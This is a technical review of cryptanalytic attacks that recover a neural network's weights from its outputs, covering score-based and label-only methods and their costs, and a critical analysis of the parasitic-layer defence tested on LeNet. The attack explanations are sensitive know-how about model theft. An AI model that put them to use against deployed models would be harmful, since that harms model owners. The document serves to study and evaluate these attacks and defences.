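Small errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. So they refine each layer before attacking the next. They calculate where the layer's critical points should be, search nearby for the real ones, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

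Finding the signs was the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. If the layers narrow enough, the attacker can change one neuron at a time, as in the example. Otherwise, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, 1,024 for 10 neurons and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

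In a technique called the neuron wiggle, the attacker starts at a critical point and chooses a small change to the input that moves the target neuron strongly, then tries both adding and subtracting it. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on. Other neurons move too and can reverse the result, so the method takes a vote over 200 critical points. The attacker could not move the target neuron alone in the test network, because changes to the input could move the 256 values in each later layer in only about 68 independent directions.

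### What the attack needs

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and receives the network's raw score, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. They describe fully connected layers, though a convolution can also be written as a matrix. The only assumption they consider fundamental is that the activation function is piecewise linear, since a smooth function has no sudden change of slope for the attacker to find.

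The attacker also needs critical points at which only one neuron switches. If neurons A and B had the same hyperplane, the difference in slopes would mix their weights. Kurian and Aysu's defence, TraintoDefend, uses this idea.

The attack needs precise answers because it divides small differences in output by small steps. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) describe in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, numbers near 6 are about 0.004 apart. Rounding the answers in the worked example to that format could change a slope measured over a step of 0.01 by up to 0.4. Longer steps reduce the error but are more likely to cross another hyperplane. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that rounding still doesn't reliably stop an adapted attack.

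### From three hidden layers to eight

The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. The largest had 100,480 parameters in a single hidden layer, and the attack recovered it in under an hour. The copy's score differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. They recovered only the signs and assumed the rest of each signature was already known. The neuron wiggle method got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all with low confidence. Two faster methods, used on the first two layers and the last layer, made no errors there. The researchers expected that testing more critical points would correct the remaining errors.

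*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, by Foerster and colleagues, disputes this. After about 15 critical points, further votes rarely helped, because some neurons lie so close to others in the same layer that no wiggle separates them. They instead attack the next layer once for each possible combination of the doubtful signs. An attack fails if even one sign is wrong, so the failures rule out the bad combinations. Ten doubtful neurons require 1,024 parallel attacks.

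They also combined the two halves of the attack into one program and extracted a complete network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, in 98 minutes. Finding signatures took far longer than finding signs. Trained networks were harder to attack than networks fitted to random data, because more of their neurons rarely switch on. Extracting the second layer took about 8 minutes for one MNIST network and 77 minutes for another that differed only in its random seed.

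Depth remained a serious problem for the attack. In a network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, it found 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer in 36 hours, and none in the eighth. The earlier result for eight layers therefore doesn't show that an attacker could extract such a network in half an hour.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Many services return a label without a score, so the attacker can't measure slopes, but she can still locate the decision boundary by finding where the label changes. The boundary is flat within each linear region and generally bends where it crosses a critical hyperplane. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, call these crossings dual points. Their attack finds them by following the boundary until it bends.

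Suppose the network in the worked example answers "yes" whenever f exceeds 6. The boundary passes through (1, 2) and is at right angles to (8, −1) on one side of that point and to (2, 2) on the other. The attacker can work out the directions of these two vectors from the labels, but not their lengths, so she can't subtract one from the other as before. She knows only that A's weights lie in the plane containing both. In a network with three or more inputs, a second dual point of the same first-layer neuron usually gives a different plane, and the line where the planes meet gives the direction of the weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *Extraction meets Distillation*.

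An earlier attack by Chen and colleagues also used only labels, but it had to try every combination of signs and handled at most four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues avoid this search by walking along the boundary in both directions from a dual point until a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. The walk tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is on, because its output then affects the later layers. The difference can be slight, and if a single walk gives the right answer only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 walks to be 99% confident.

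They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, and recovered the weights to high precision. However, they assumed that the earlier layers were already known perfectly, calculated gradients from the network instead of estimating them from labels, and left out the weeks needed to group dual points by neuron. The result supports each part of the attack but isn't a complete extraction from labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the grouping several orders of magnitude faster.

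### Is hard-label extraction really polynomial?

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) question whether that attack runs in polynomial time. The attack assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. In trained networks, they found neurons that were on for almost every input, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. A neuron that never switches has no critical points. The attacker can ignore such a neuron if it is always off, but if it is always on, its output affects every later layer.

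They also offer a workaround called cross-layer extraction. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the neuron's weights effectively merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can estimate the combined weights from the next layer's critical points. The copy is accurate as long as the neuron stays on.

Their objection is therefore strongest against the claim that an attacker can recover every weight in polynomial time, and it matters less to an attacker who only wants a working copy. How common these neurons are is also unclear. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained network, and Ito's team found none in the four networks in its next study. None of those networks had more than eight hidden layers, so the problem could still be serious in deeper ones.

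That next study, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), describes the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. It replaces the long walks with a calculation on data the attacker already has. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction perpendicular to the boundary only on the side where that neuron is on. In the worked example, the cosine between A's weights and the perpendicular is 0.94 on the side where A is on and 0.32 on the other. Other neurons obscure this pattern in larger networks, so the method corrects for their directions and combines about 50 dual points. Given accurate signatures, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

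The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. It recovered every neuron except a few that were almost always off. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of random noise inputs, which doesn't directly show how the copies perform on pictures. The weights are better evidence, because after rescaling, each recovered weight vector lay within 0.00001 of the true one.

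### More outputs and other kinds of network

Most classifiers compute one score per class, so an attacker who sees all the scores gets several measurements from each query. Suppose the worked example had a second output, to which A contributed with a weight of −1. When A switched on, the slopes of that output would change by (−2, 1), again a multiple of A's weights. The slope changes for all the outputs therefore form a matrix of rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same vector. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) looked for the rank-one matrix closest to the noisy measurements. This gave better signatures without extra queries, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. They improved only this step of the attack and did not use it to extract whole networks.

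Leaky ReLU, a common variant, multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. Its slope still changes suddenly at zero, and even a neuron below zero passes on some information, which should make deeper layers easier to reach. Biswas and colleagues recovered between 51 and 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial network they tested with Leaky ReLU, and none with ordinary ReLU. Leaky ReLU didn't make recovery easier in every architecture or layer. Their program also had access to the target's gradients, internal values and true weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

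When the sign search no longer had access to the true weights, it recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their attack applies to convolutional networks without modification, since a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. Specialised attacks can exploit the convolution's repeated weights. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* works filter by filter on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture. It also cites a paper by Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, presented at the Crypto conference in August 2026, on extracting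 networks with "non-linear activations". Extraction attacks may therefore depend less on piecewise linearity than they seemed to in 2020.

### How far the attacks reach

The table compares the main experiments. A score is a precise numerical output.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | What the experiment recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, widest | Score | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | Whole network | 3 million queries, under an hour |
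| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, deepest | Score | 3 hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | Whole network | 230,000 queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Score | 8 hidden layers, 1.25 million parameters | Signs only | About 30 minutes on 256 cores |
| Foerster and colleagues | Score | 2 hidden layers, 16,721 parameters | Whole network | 98 minutes |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Label | 4 hidden layers, 935,370 parameters | Each layer separately, with earlier layers given | About 16 hours for signatures and 8.5 for signs, without grouping |
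| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Label | 6 hidden layers, 14,090 parameters | Almost the whole network | 106 billion queries |

Each experiment on a network with around a million parameters either tested only part of an attack or gave the attacker extra information. The complete extractions were of much smaller networks. Even ResNet-20, the small network in most of the PNI experiments, has about 270,000 parameters. Ito and colleagues report that a complete attack that uses scores to extract trained networks also appeared at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026.

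Numerical precision is the other main limit. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks they study, which use 16-bit arithmetic, because the attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and simple architectures. They also cite Coqueret and colleagues, who extend extraction to networks that aren't fully connected.

Attacks that use only labels also need far more queries. For Ito and colleagues, going from four hidden layers to six increased the number of queries about twentyfold, from 5 billion to 106 billion. At 1,000 queries per second, the larger attack would take more than three years.

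## How do layers trained on a noisy identity disguise a network's structure?

Parasitic layers pass on the activations they receive almost unchanged, but each of their ReLU neurons can add a critical hyperplane, which an attacker then has to distinguish from the original ones. Layers that copied their input perfectly would add nothing the attacker could notice. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the layers to copy their input plus a frozen noise vector, and restrict the layers' biases so that they can't reproduce the noise harmlessly. They prove part of their claim that this adds real obstacles and argue that the rest is plausible. A convolutional filter can probably learn only a small part of the noise.

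### Building the layers

The training set has 10,000 inputs, each a 16 by 16 square of random numbers between 0 and 1. Before training, the designer draws one vector N of 256 Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and, in most of the experiments, a standard deviation of 0.2. The correct output for an input x is x + N, with the same N for every input.

If each label carried fresh noise instead, the network would just learn to copy its input. Under a squared loss, the best prediction for x is the average of all the labels it might have had, which would be x itself.

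The network has four convolutional layers with 5 by 5 filters and a ReLU after each. The first three layers have two channels and the last has one, giving 50 + 100 + 100 + 50 = 300 weights and at most seven biases. If every layer keeps the 16 by 16 size, the network has 3 × 512 + 256 = 1,792 neurons, so its few hundred weights could add well over a thousand hyperplanes. One pass takes about 77,000 multiplications. A second version adds batch normalisation between each convolution and its ReLU.

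To protect a finished model, the owner picks 256 values from the output of one of its layers, arranges them in a square, runs them through the parasitic layers and puts the results back in the same positions. All other activations bypass the parasitic layers. Chabanne and colleagues usually took the first or last 256 values, but suggest that a random choice would also work and that different parts of a layer could have different parasitic layers.

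Training the parasitic layers uses random numbers and does not involve the model, so the owner can prepare a stock of them in advance and choose those that suit a particular model. The noise must be weak enough to leave the model's accuracy nearly unchanged.

### Why convolutions learn to copy

A convolutional filter copies its input exactly if its central weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Training can get close to this with very little data. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to reproduce a single picture, a handwritten 7. Convolutional networks with up to five layers copied unfamiliar pictures fairly accurately, apart from some artefacts at the edges, but those with 20 layers output the 7 whatever they received. When trained on 60,000 digits, even a 20-layer convolutional network learned to copy patterns that weren't digits, whereas a ten-layer fully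 connected network copied only digits well.

Convolutions have an advantage here because they use the same weights everywhere. Every pixel of the training picture gives an equation for the same few weights, so one picture supplies many equations. For a single convolutional layer without a ReLU, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average squared error after training on one picture is at most of the order of

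m(m/C − r)/C

where m is the number of weights, C the number of channels in the picture, and r the number of linearly independent patches it contains. A 5 by 5 filter on a one-channel picture has m = 25 and C = 1. A random 16 by 16 picture has 144 complete patches, almost certainly including 25 independent ones, so r = 25 and the bound is zero. One such picture is enough to determine the filter, and Chabanne and colleagues use 10,000.

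A fully connected layer of the same size has 65,536 weights, but one picture gives only 256 equations for them. Training leaves the part of the weights that these equations don't determine at its random starting values, so the layer adds random patterns to any unfamiliar input.

With ReLUs between the layers, copying is harder because a ReLU erases negative numbers. One solution is to carry the positive and negative parts separately and recombine them at the end, since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). This takes twice as many hidden channels as the input has. Another is to add a bias large enough that nothing is negative when it reaches the ReLU, then subtract it afterwards.

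Chabanne and colleagues chose two hidden channels based on the first solution, which Zhang and colleagues had written out. That solution shows that two channels can copy an input, but not that training will find a way to do so. When Zhang and colleagues trained three-channel networks on a single picture, the copies often lost the centre of the image. Training on 10,000 inputs should reduce this problem.

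### Why a perfect copy hides nothing

Suppose a neuron in the original model has the value z before its ReLU. It outputs ReLU(z), and the attacker sees a kink in the model's output where z = 0. If a parasitic neuron copies ReLU(z) exactly, it outputs ReLU(ReLU(z)), which equals ReLU(z). The parasitic neuron switches at the same point as the original, so there is still only one kink.

Copying with a large bias has a similar result. ReLU(a + 10) − 10 equals a whenever a is above −10, and the neuron that computes it switches only at a = −10. If the parasitic layers come after a ReLU, a is never negative, so the neuron stays on for every query and its weights merge with those of the next layer.

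A slightly inaccurate copy is no better. If the parasitic neuron has a bias of −0.001, the result is ReLU(ReLU(z) − 0.001), which equals ReLU(z − 0.001), so the kink moves only a tiny distance, parallel to itself. The attacker recovers the original weights, with an error of 0.001 in the bias, and has no reason to suspect an extra layer. Chabanne and colleagues describe both failures, in which the new hyperplanes either lie far outside the range of the inputs or run close and parallel to the old ones.

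Adding frozen noise to the target doesn't solve this on its own, because a bias can absorb it. Suppose the noise at one position is −0.2 and the layers reproduce it with a bias of −0.2. The result is ReLU(z − 0.2). The kink moves further than before but stays parallel to the old one, so the attacker still recovers the original weights. If the noise is +0.2, the kink doesn't move, and the next layer appears to have a different bias.

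Chabanne and colleagues therefore either remove the biases or keep the length of the bias vector below 0.05. For a single layer without a bias, whose filter they write as a matrix C, the training task becomes

Cx = x + N for every x

This has no solution, because setting x to zero gives 0 = N. The closest the layer can get, Chabanne and colleagues point out, is

C\*x = x + N\*(x)

where the noise N\*(x) now depends on the input. An offset that varies from input to input can tilt a hyperplane as well as shift it.

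### An example on the unit square

For example, a linear layer with no bias might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and frozen noise (0.2, −0.2). The layer fits the labels by least squares. It can copy x exactly, so the only difficulty is producing the constant offsets from inputs that vary.

By symmetry, the best substitute for the constant 1 has the form k(x₁ + x₂). The average of x₁ + x₂ is 1 and the average of its square is 7/6, so the squared error is smallest at k = 6/7. Multiplying by the noise gives offsets of 0.171(x₁ + x₂) and −0.171(x₁ + x₂), and the outputs are

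y₁ = 1.171x₁ + 0.171x₂

y₂ = 0.829x₂ − 0.171x₁

The table compares them with the labels at a few points.

| Input | Label | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.134, 0.066) | (0.134, 0.066) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.671, 0.329) | (0.671, 0.329) |
| (1, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.1) | (1.189, −0.089) | (1.189, 0) |
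| (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (1.343, 0.657) | (1.343, 0.657) |

The offset is missing at the origin and too large in the opposite corner. On average over the square, one seventh of the squared noise remains unlearned.

After the ReLU, the second output creates a new kink along the line x₂ ≈ 0.207x₁, which crosses the square from the origin. The second neuron is off in the triangle below this line, about 10% of the square. An attacker who measured the slopes on either side of the line would find the signature (−0.207, 1), which doesn't match any neuron in the original network. Both weights of the first output are positive, so it reaches zero only at the origin and creates no kink.

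The parasitic layer also changes where later neurons switch. Suppose one of them originally switched at x₁ = 0.5. With a bias, the layer could have reproduced the noise exactly, and this neuron would switch along the parallel line x₁ = 0.3. Without a bias, it switches where 1.171x₁ + 0.171x₂ = 0.5. This line runs from (0.427, 0) at the bottom of the square to (0.281, 1) at the top, a tilt of about 8 degrees. An attacker unaware of the parasitic layer would recover the signature (1, 0.146) instead of (1, 0).

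A tilted line need not cross its old position inside the square, although Chabanne and colleagues infer from the varying noise that the new hyperplanes intersect the original ones. Here the neuron's new line would meet its old one at x₂ = −0.5, outside the square. Above the new kink, any later neuron's line that moves can cross its former position only at the origin, because the offset is proportional to x₁ + x₂, which is zero nowhere else in that part of the square. The new kink does cross the tilted line, at about (0.41, 0.09), so the parasitic layer still divides the square differently.

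### Ways around the bias limit

Layers whose biases are limited to 0.05 can still shift their input by more than that. One of the two channels could carry the input x while the other produced a constant 0.04 from its bias. A later weight of 5 would scale that constant to 0.2, so the output would be x + 0.2, an exact translation. Gradient descent may not find this solution. Chabanne and colleagues accept that layers with a small bias can partly translate their input, and suggest this as a reason for the small loss of accuracy they observed.

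Removing all the biases is a stricter constraint. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The learned noise therefore grows in proportion to the activations and vanishes when they are all zero. If the model's activations are five times larger than the parasitic layers' training inputs, the noise is five times larger too. A noise level that looks harmless on numbers between 0 and 1 may therefore be too strong or too weak inside a real model.

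Batch normalisation complicates both restrictions. It subtracts the mean, which cancels any bias in the convolution just before it, and its learned shift can take that bias's place. Limiting the convolution's bias therefore achieves little unless the limit also covers the shift. The paper uses the symbol β for both quantities and doesn't make clear whether the limit covers the shift.

Chabanne and colleagues added normalisation to keep the new hyperplanes near the inputs that the model receives. If a channel's values centre on zero before the ReLU, roughly half of them are negative, so its neurons switch on and off for ordinary inputs. This makes it harder for the layer to copy its input by using a large bias to keep the neurons on, as long as the learned shift stays small.

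### How much noise can a shared filter learn?

A constant is easier to imitate with more inputs, and a 5 by 5 filter has 25, compared with two for the unit square. The average of many independent random numbers is almost the same every time, so a layer can use it in place of a bias. For n inputs, the same least-squares calculation leaves 1/(3n + 1) of the squared noise unlearned, which is 1/7 for two inputs, 1/76 for 25 and 1/769 for 256.

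The tilt shrinks as the fit improves. For an offset of 0.2, the line in the example tilted by about 8 degrees. The corresponding hyperplane tilts by about 4 degrees with 25 inputs and by less than 1.5 degrees with 256. Removing the bias prevents an exact translation, as Chabanne and colleagues argue, but a large enough layer can come very close to one on its training data. Real activations are less uniform than random numbers, so the imitation bias would vary more inside a model and tilt the hyperplanes less predictably.

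This task is also difficult for a convolution because a filter applies the same weights at all 256 positions, while the noise vector has a different value at each. A uniform offset can at best match the average of the noise. For 256 independent values with a standard deviation of 0.2, that average is typically about 0.2/16 = 0.0125, one sixteenth of the intended strength. For the same reason, a single bias per channel couldn't absorb the whole vector, so the paper's account of the bias applies strictly only to noise that is equal everywhere or to layers with a separate bias for each neuron.

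The edges partly get around this limit. Convolutions that keep the size of their input usually surround it with zeros, so a filter can produce different outputs near an edge than in the middle. After four 5 by 5 layers, each output depends on a 17 by 17 area, which extends past an edge from every position in a 16 by 16 square. The deepest networks of Zhang and colleagues used this to build a fixed image inwards from the border, but they had 20 layers and 128 channels. A network with 300 weights has little room to store 256 arbitrary offsets while also copying its input.

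The trained layers therefore probably copy their input more closely than "noisy identity" suggests. Chabanne and colleagues expect layers without a bias to tend towards the identity without noise. The layers can still disturb the model, and do change some of its adversarial examples, but a small network that copies imperfectly could have the same effects without any noise in its labels. Training the same layers on noiseless labels would show how much the noise contributes.

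The final ReLU adds another imperfection because it cannot output negative numbers. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 and inputs uniform between 0 and 1, about 8% of the labels are negative.

### Do the new neurons have hyperplanes of their own?

If two neurons always switch together, an attacker can find only one hyperplane for the pair. Chabanne and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, either between a parasitic neuron and an original one or between two parasitic neurons. Their clearest case is a convolution placed directly after the model's first layer.

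Let neuron i belong to the first layer and neuron j to the convolution that follows. The proof assumes that the rows of the first layer's weight matrix are linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Then, for any list of first-layer values, some input to the model produces it.

1. Choose an input for which every value in j's window is zero, including that of i, except for a single 1 at some other position.
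2. The value of j is then the filter weight w at that position plus the bias β.
3. If i and j shared a hyperplane, j would have to be zero here too, so w would equal −β.
4. Repeating this for each of the other positions shows that all the filter's weights, apart from the one on i, would have to equal −β.

Chabanne and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, a trained filter doesn't have this form. Replacing the 1 with a 2 strengthens this step, because it gives 2w + β = 0, which together with w + β = 0 leaves only w = 0 and β = 0. The filter would then need no bias and a single non-zero weight, on i, which would make it an exact copy up to scale.

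The only exception to the argument is therefore the identity function, which is the training target when no noise is added. A filter that nearly copies its input has a different hyperplane from the original, but the two may be very close, so the noise has to move them apart.

Two neurons i and j in the same parasitic layer have different hyperplanes because their windows differ. Suppose some value lies in i's window but not in j's, and its filter weight isn't zero. At an input where j is zero, the hyperplanes already differ if i isn't zero. If i is also zero, increasing the value that only i receives makes i nonzero and leaves j at zero, so the hyperplanes still differ.

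Chabanne and colleagues have no proof for deeper layers, because nobody can freely choose the values entering such a layer. They argue that a shared hyperplane is very unlikely, since it would require an equation between many activations to hold at every point along it. Layers further apart are even less likely to share one, because the ReLUs between them bend the later neuron's hyperplane. The argument uses phrases such as "with high probability" informally, since the paper doesn't define a probability distribution over trained filters and training doesn't draw weights at random.

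The assumption of independent rows is also restrictive, because it can't hold if the first layer has more neurons than the model has inputs, as is common in convolutional networks. The standard form of LeNet, the small digit classifier that Chabanne and colleagues protect, applies six filters to the image, so it has several times as many first-layer neurons as pixels. The conclusion may still be true for such a network, but the proof doesn't establish it.

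The argument for neurons in the same layer is also incomplete, because it covers only neurons with different windows. With two channels, each position has two neurons that share a window. In the explicit copy that Zhang and colleagues wrote down, these two neurons have central weights of 1 and −1, so they switch at the same place. The two channels may therefore supply fewer separate hyperplanes than the 1,792 neurons counted.

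Even a complete proof would show only that the new hyperplanes are distinct. To hinder extraction, they must also lie where the attacker searches, and the neurons that produce them must affect the output enough for her to measure.

### What the method takes from PNI

Chabanne and colleagues cite PNI as their model for adding noise, but the two methods differ in almost every respect.

| | PNI | Parasitic layers |
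|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | The model's weights and α together | The parasitic layers alone |
| Training data | Clean and adversarial images | Random numbers |
| Where the noise enters | Weights, activations or input | The labels of the copying task |
| When the noise is drawn | At every forward pass | Once, before training |
| What sets its strength | Training, through α | The designer |
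| Is the finished network random? | Yes | No, unless the owner swaps layers |
| Purpose | Resisting adversarial examples | Hindering recovery of the weights |

Chabanne et al. were mistaken to call PNI's noise fixed. Popovic et al. define it as a random variable when they restate the method, and He et al. report variation between trials in a trained ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images only when the noise is on.

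The difference matters because fixed noise on a weight would only give a different weight, and scaling that noise by a trainable coefficient would give the network almost no new ability.

The methods share a problem, which is that training can easily neutralise the noise. PNI's α shrinks towards zero when the network is trained without adversarial examples. In the copying task, the noise is part of the correct answer, so the layers learn to reproduce it, but they do so in the simplest way available, with a bias.

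### Swapping the layers between queries

Since parasitic layers are small and separate from the model, a server could replace them while it runs. Chabanne and colleagues briefly suggest this. Between queries, the server would remove the current layers and insert different ones at random places in the model. Each set would still contain frozen noise, but the network as a whole would no longer be deterministic, and the same picture could occasionally get two different labels.

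Changing the layers between queries would distort the attacker's measurements of slopes. Suppose the attacker measures a slope from two queries 0.01 apart, and the server changes the layers between them. If the outputs of the two versions of the network differ by 0.05, the measured slope is off by 5. That error is almost as large as the gap between the slopes of 8 and 2 that the attacker needed to tell apart in the earlier extraction example.

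Repeating queries would help the attacker, as it does against fresh noise. Suppose the server chooses at random among ten sets of parasitic layers and three places to insert them, which makes 30 versions of the network. She would need to repeat a query about 120 times, on average, to see all 30 answers. If the scores are precise, she could then track each version's answer separately from one query to the next, at least when the queries are close together. A larger stock of layers would strengthen the defence and need little storage, because each set has only about 300 numbers.

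Swapping the inserted layers could even reveal which hyperplanes are original. Neurons before the inserted layers don't depend on them, so their critical hyperplanes stay in place while the parasitic ones change. An attacker who found the same hyperplane in every version of the network could reasonably attribute it to the original model.

Later work removes this clue by placing the changing layers at the model's input, before any original layer. *Parasite* (2022) applies the idea against attackers who measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Such an attacker typically guesses a weight, predicts the emissions from multiplying it by a known input, and compares the prediction with her measurements. If parasitic layers first alter the input differently on each run, she no longer knows which number the weight multiplied. The doctoral thesis *Software protections for artificial neural networks*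 says that fixed parasitic layers don't stop this kind of attack. Both works support the changing version with simulations.

The thesis also inserts changing auto-encoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input, to resist adversarial examples, PNI's original purpose. Idemia has since applied for a patent on a related method. *Method for Securely Using a First Neural Network on an Input Data* (European Patent Office, 2023) describes inserting, before a chosen layer, an auto-encoder trained to add "parasitic noise".

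According to Prosecution Insights' *Method for the Secure Use of a First Neural Network*, one claim in the US version of the application covers computing the noise for each training example from a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data into a fixed-length and practically unpredictable string. A repeated example always gets the same noise, but two almost identical examples get unrelated noise. An auto-encoder can't learn to compute such a hash from examples, so on a new input it would add whatever it had generalised from its training set. If the unrelated noise values of similar examples averaged out during training, its output would be close to a plain copy of the input.

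## How well has the parasitic-layer defence been tested?

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to extract a network that contains parasitic layers, which would be the most direct test of the defence. Chabanne and colleagues measured how the layers affect the accuracy and the adversarial examples of a small digit classifier, but these measurements don't show how hard the weights are to recover. The follow-up work on physical attacks relies on simulations.

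### The experiments on LeNet

Chabanne and colleagues protected two versions of LeNet trained on MNIST. The plain version classified 98.78% of digits correctly, and the version with batch normalisation after its convolutions classified 99.11%. For each protected network, they reported the new accuracy and M_adv, the share of adversarial examples for the original model that no longer fool the protected one.

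The adversarial examples came from FGSM attacks on the original network, using the first 200 MNIST images. Each attack started with a change of 0.05 per pixel and increased it in steps of 0.05 until the network misclassified the image. The protected network was then given the same altered image. An M_adv of 25% means that 50 of the 200 examples did not work on the protected network.

In the first set of experiments, the parasitic layers processed 256 values from LeNet's second convolutional layer, and the frozen noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then M_adv. "Small bias" means the length of the bias vector stayed below 0.05.

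| Parasitic layers | Plain LeNet | Normalised LeNet, inserted after the ReLU | Normalised LeNet, inserted before the normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation, small bias | 98.69%, 24.5% | 99.24%, 17.5% | 96.64%, 37.5% |
| No normalisation, no bias | 98.70%, 19% | 99.14%, 14% | 98.13%, 39% |
| Normalisation, small bias | 98.50%, 28% | 99.18%, 17% | 99.05%, 27.5% |
| Normalisation, no bias | 98.67%, 22% | 99.15%, 12% | 99.16%, 14% |

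The two highest values of M_adv came with the two largest losses of accuracy. In one setting, accuracy fell from 99.11% to 98.13%, which more than doubles the number of errors. In the other, it fell to 96.64%, which nearly quadruples it. In the other ten settings, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original and M_adv ranged from 12% to 28%.

Chabanne and colleagues then applied parasitic layers to the whole output of the first convolutional layer in the normalised LeNet, with three strengths of noise.

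| Parasitic layers | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, no bias | 99.11%, 9% | 99.09%, 34% | 99.02%, 34% |
| Normalisation, small bias | 93.58%, 48% | 99.05%, 32% | 97.55%, 46.5% |
| No normalisation, no bias | 99.18%, 16.5% | 98.28%, 42% | 93.33%, 52% |
| No normalisation, small bias | 98.79%, 46.5% | 98.00%, 48% | 98.27%, 45% |

They concluded that weak noise on every neuron in a layer works better than stronger noise on a few. The comparison alone can't establish this, because it also changes which layer receives the noise. But in their combined experiments, adding a parasitic network to the first layer made almost no difference, which fits their explanation if that network covered only a small part of the layer.

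The strength of the noise doesn't predict the results well. With normalisation and a small bias, the weakest noise reduced accuracy the most, and doubling the noise restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Each setting has a single result, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the outcome may depend as much on the particular noise vector and training run as on the noise level. An owner could train many parasitic networks and keep a good one, as Chabanne and colleagues suggest, but would then need fresh images to measure how good it was.

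Finally, they inserted two or three parasitic networks at once around the second layer. M_adv ranged from 25.5% to 43%, while accuracy stayed between 98.89% and 99.19%. Two designs that had scored 27.5% and 17% separately scored 37% together, close to the 40% or so expected if each disabled examples independently of the other. Each network therefore seems to add its own small disturbance, with little loss of accuracy.

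### What M_adv measures

M_adv is very sensitive to small movements of the class boundary, because FGSM stopped at the first step that worked and left every example just past the boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the crossing points are spread evenly within a step, the examples overshoot by an average of 0.025 per pixel, or about 6 grey levels out of 255. Suppose the parasitic layers move the boundary 0.025 further away for half of the images and 0.025 closer for the rest. Half of the first group's examples would then stop working, giving an M_adv of 25%. Accuracy would barely change, because few ordinary digits lie that close to the boundary.

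A shift of this kind can occur without hiding any weights. The earlier linear classifier has weights (3, 4) and gives an input a score of 1, where a positive score is correct. FGSM lowers the score by 7ε, so the attack fails at ε = 0.05 and 0.10 but succeeds at 0.15, where the score is −0.05. Adding the frozen vector (0.1, −0.05) to every input raises every score by 0.1. The adversarial example made at ε = 0.15 then scores 0.05 and no longer works, so it counts towards M_adv. But the weights are still (3, 4), and an attacker could recover them as easily as before.

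The bias results suggest that this could be happening in LeNet too. Chabanne and colleagues restrict the biases to keep the layers from merely shifting their input. If M_adv measured protection, it should tend to be higher when the layers have no bias, but across the two tables it is higher with a small bias in nine of the twelve comparisons.

They say this is because layers without a bias end up closer to a plain copy. They also argue that layers with a small bias must have changed the slopes of the hyperplanes, because accuracy fell too little to account for such a high M_adv. That doesn't follow, since a shift too small to affect ordinary digits can still disable adversarial examples that lie right beside the boundary.

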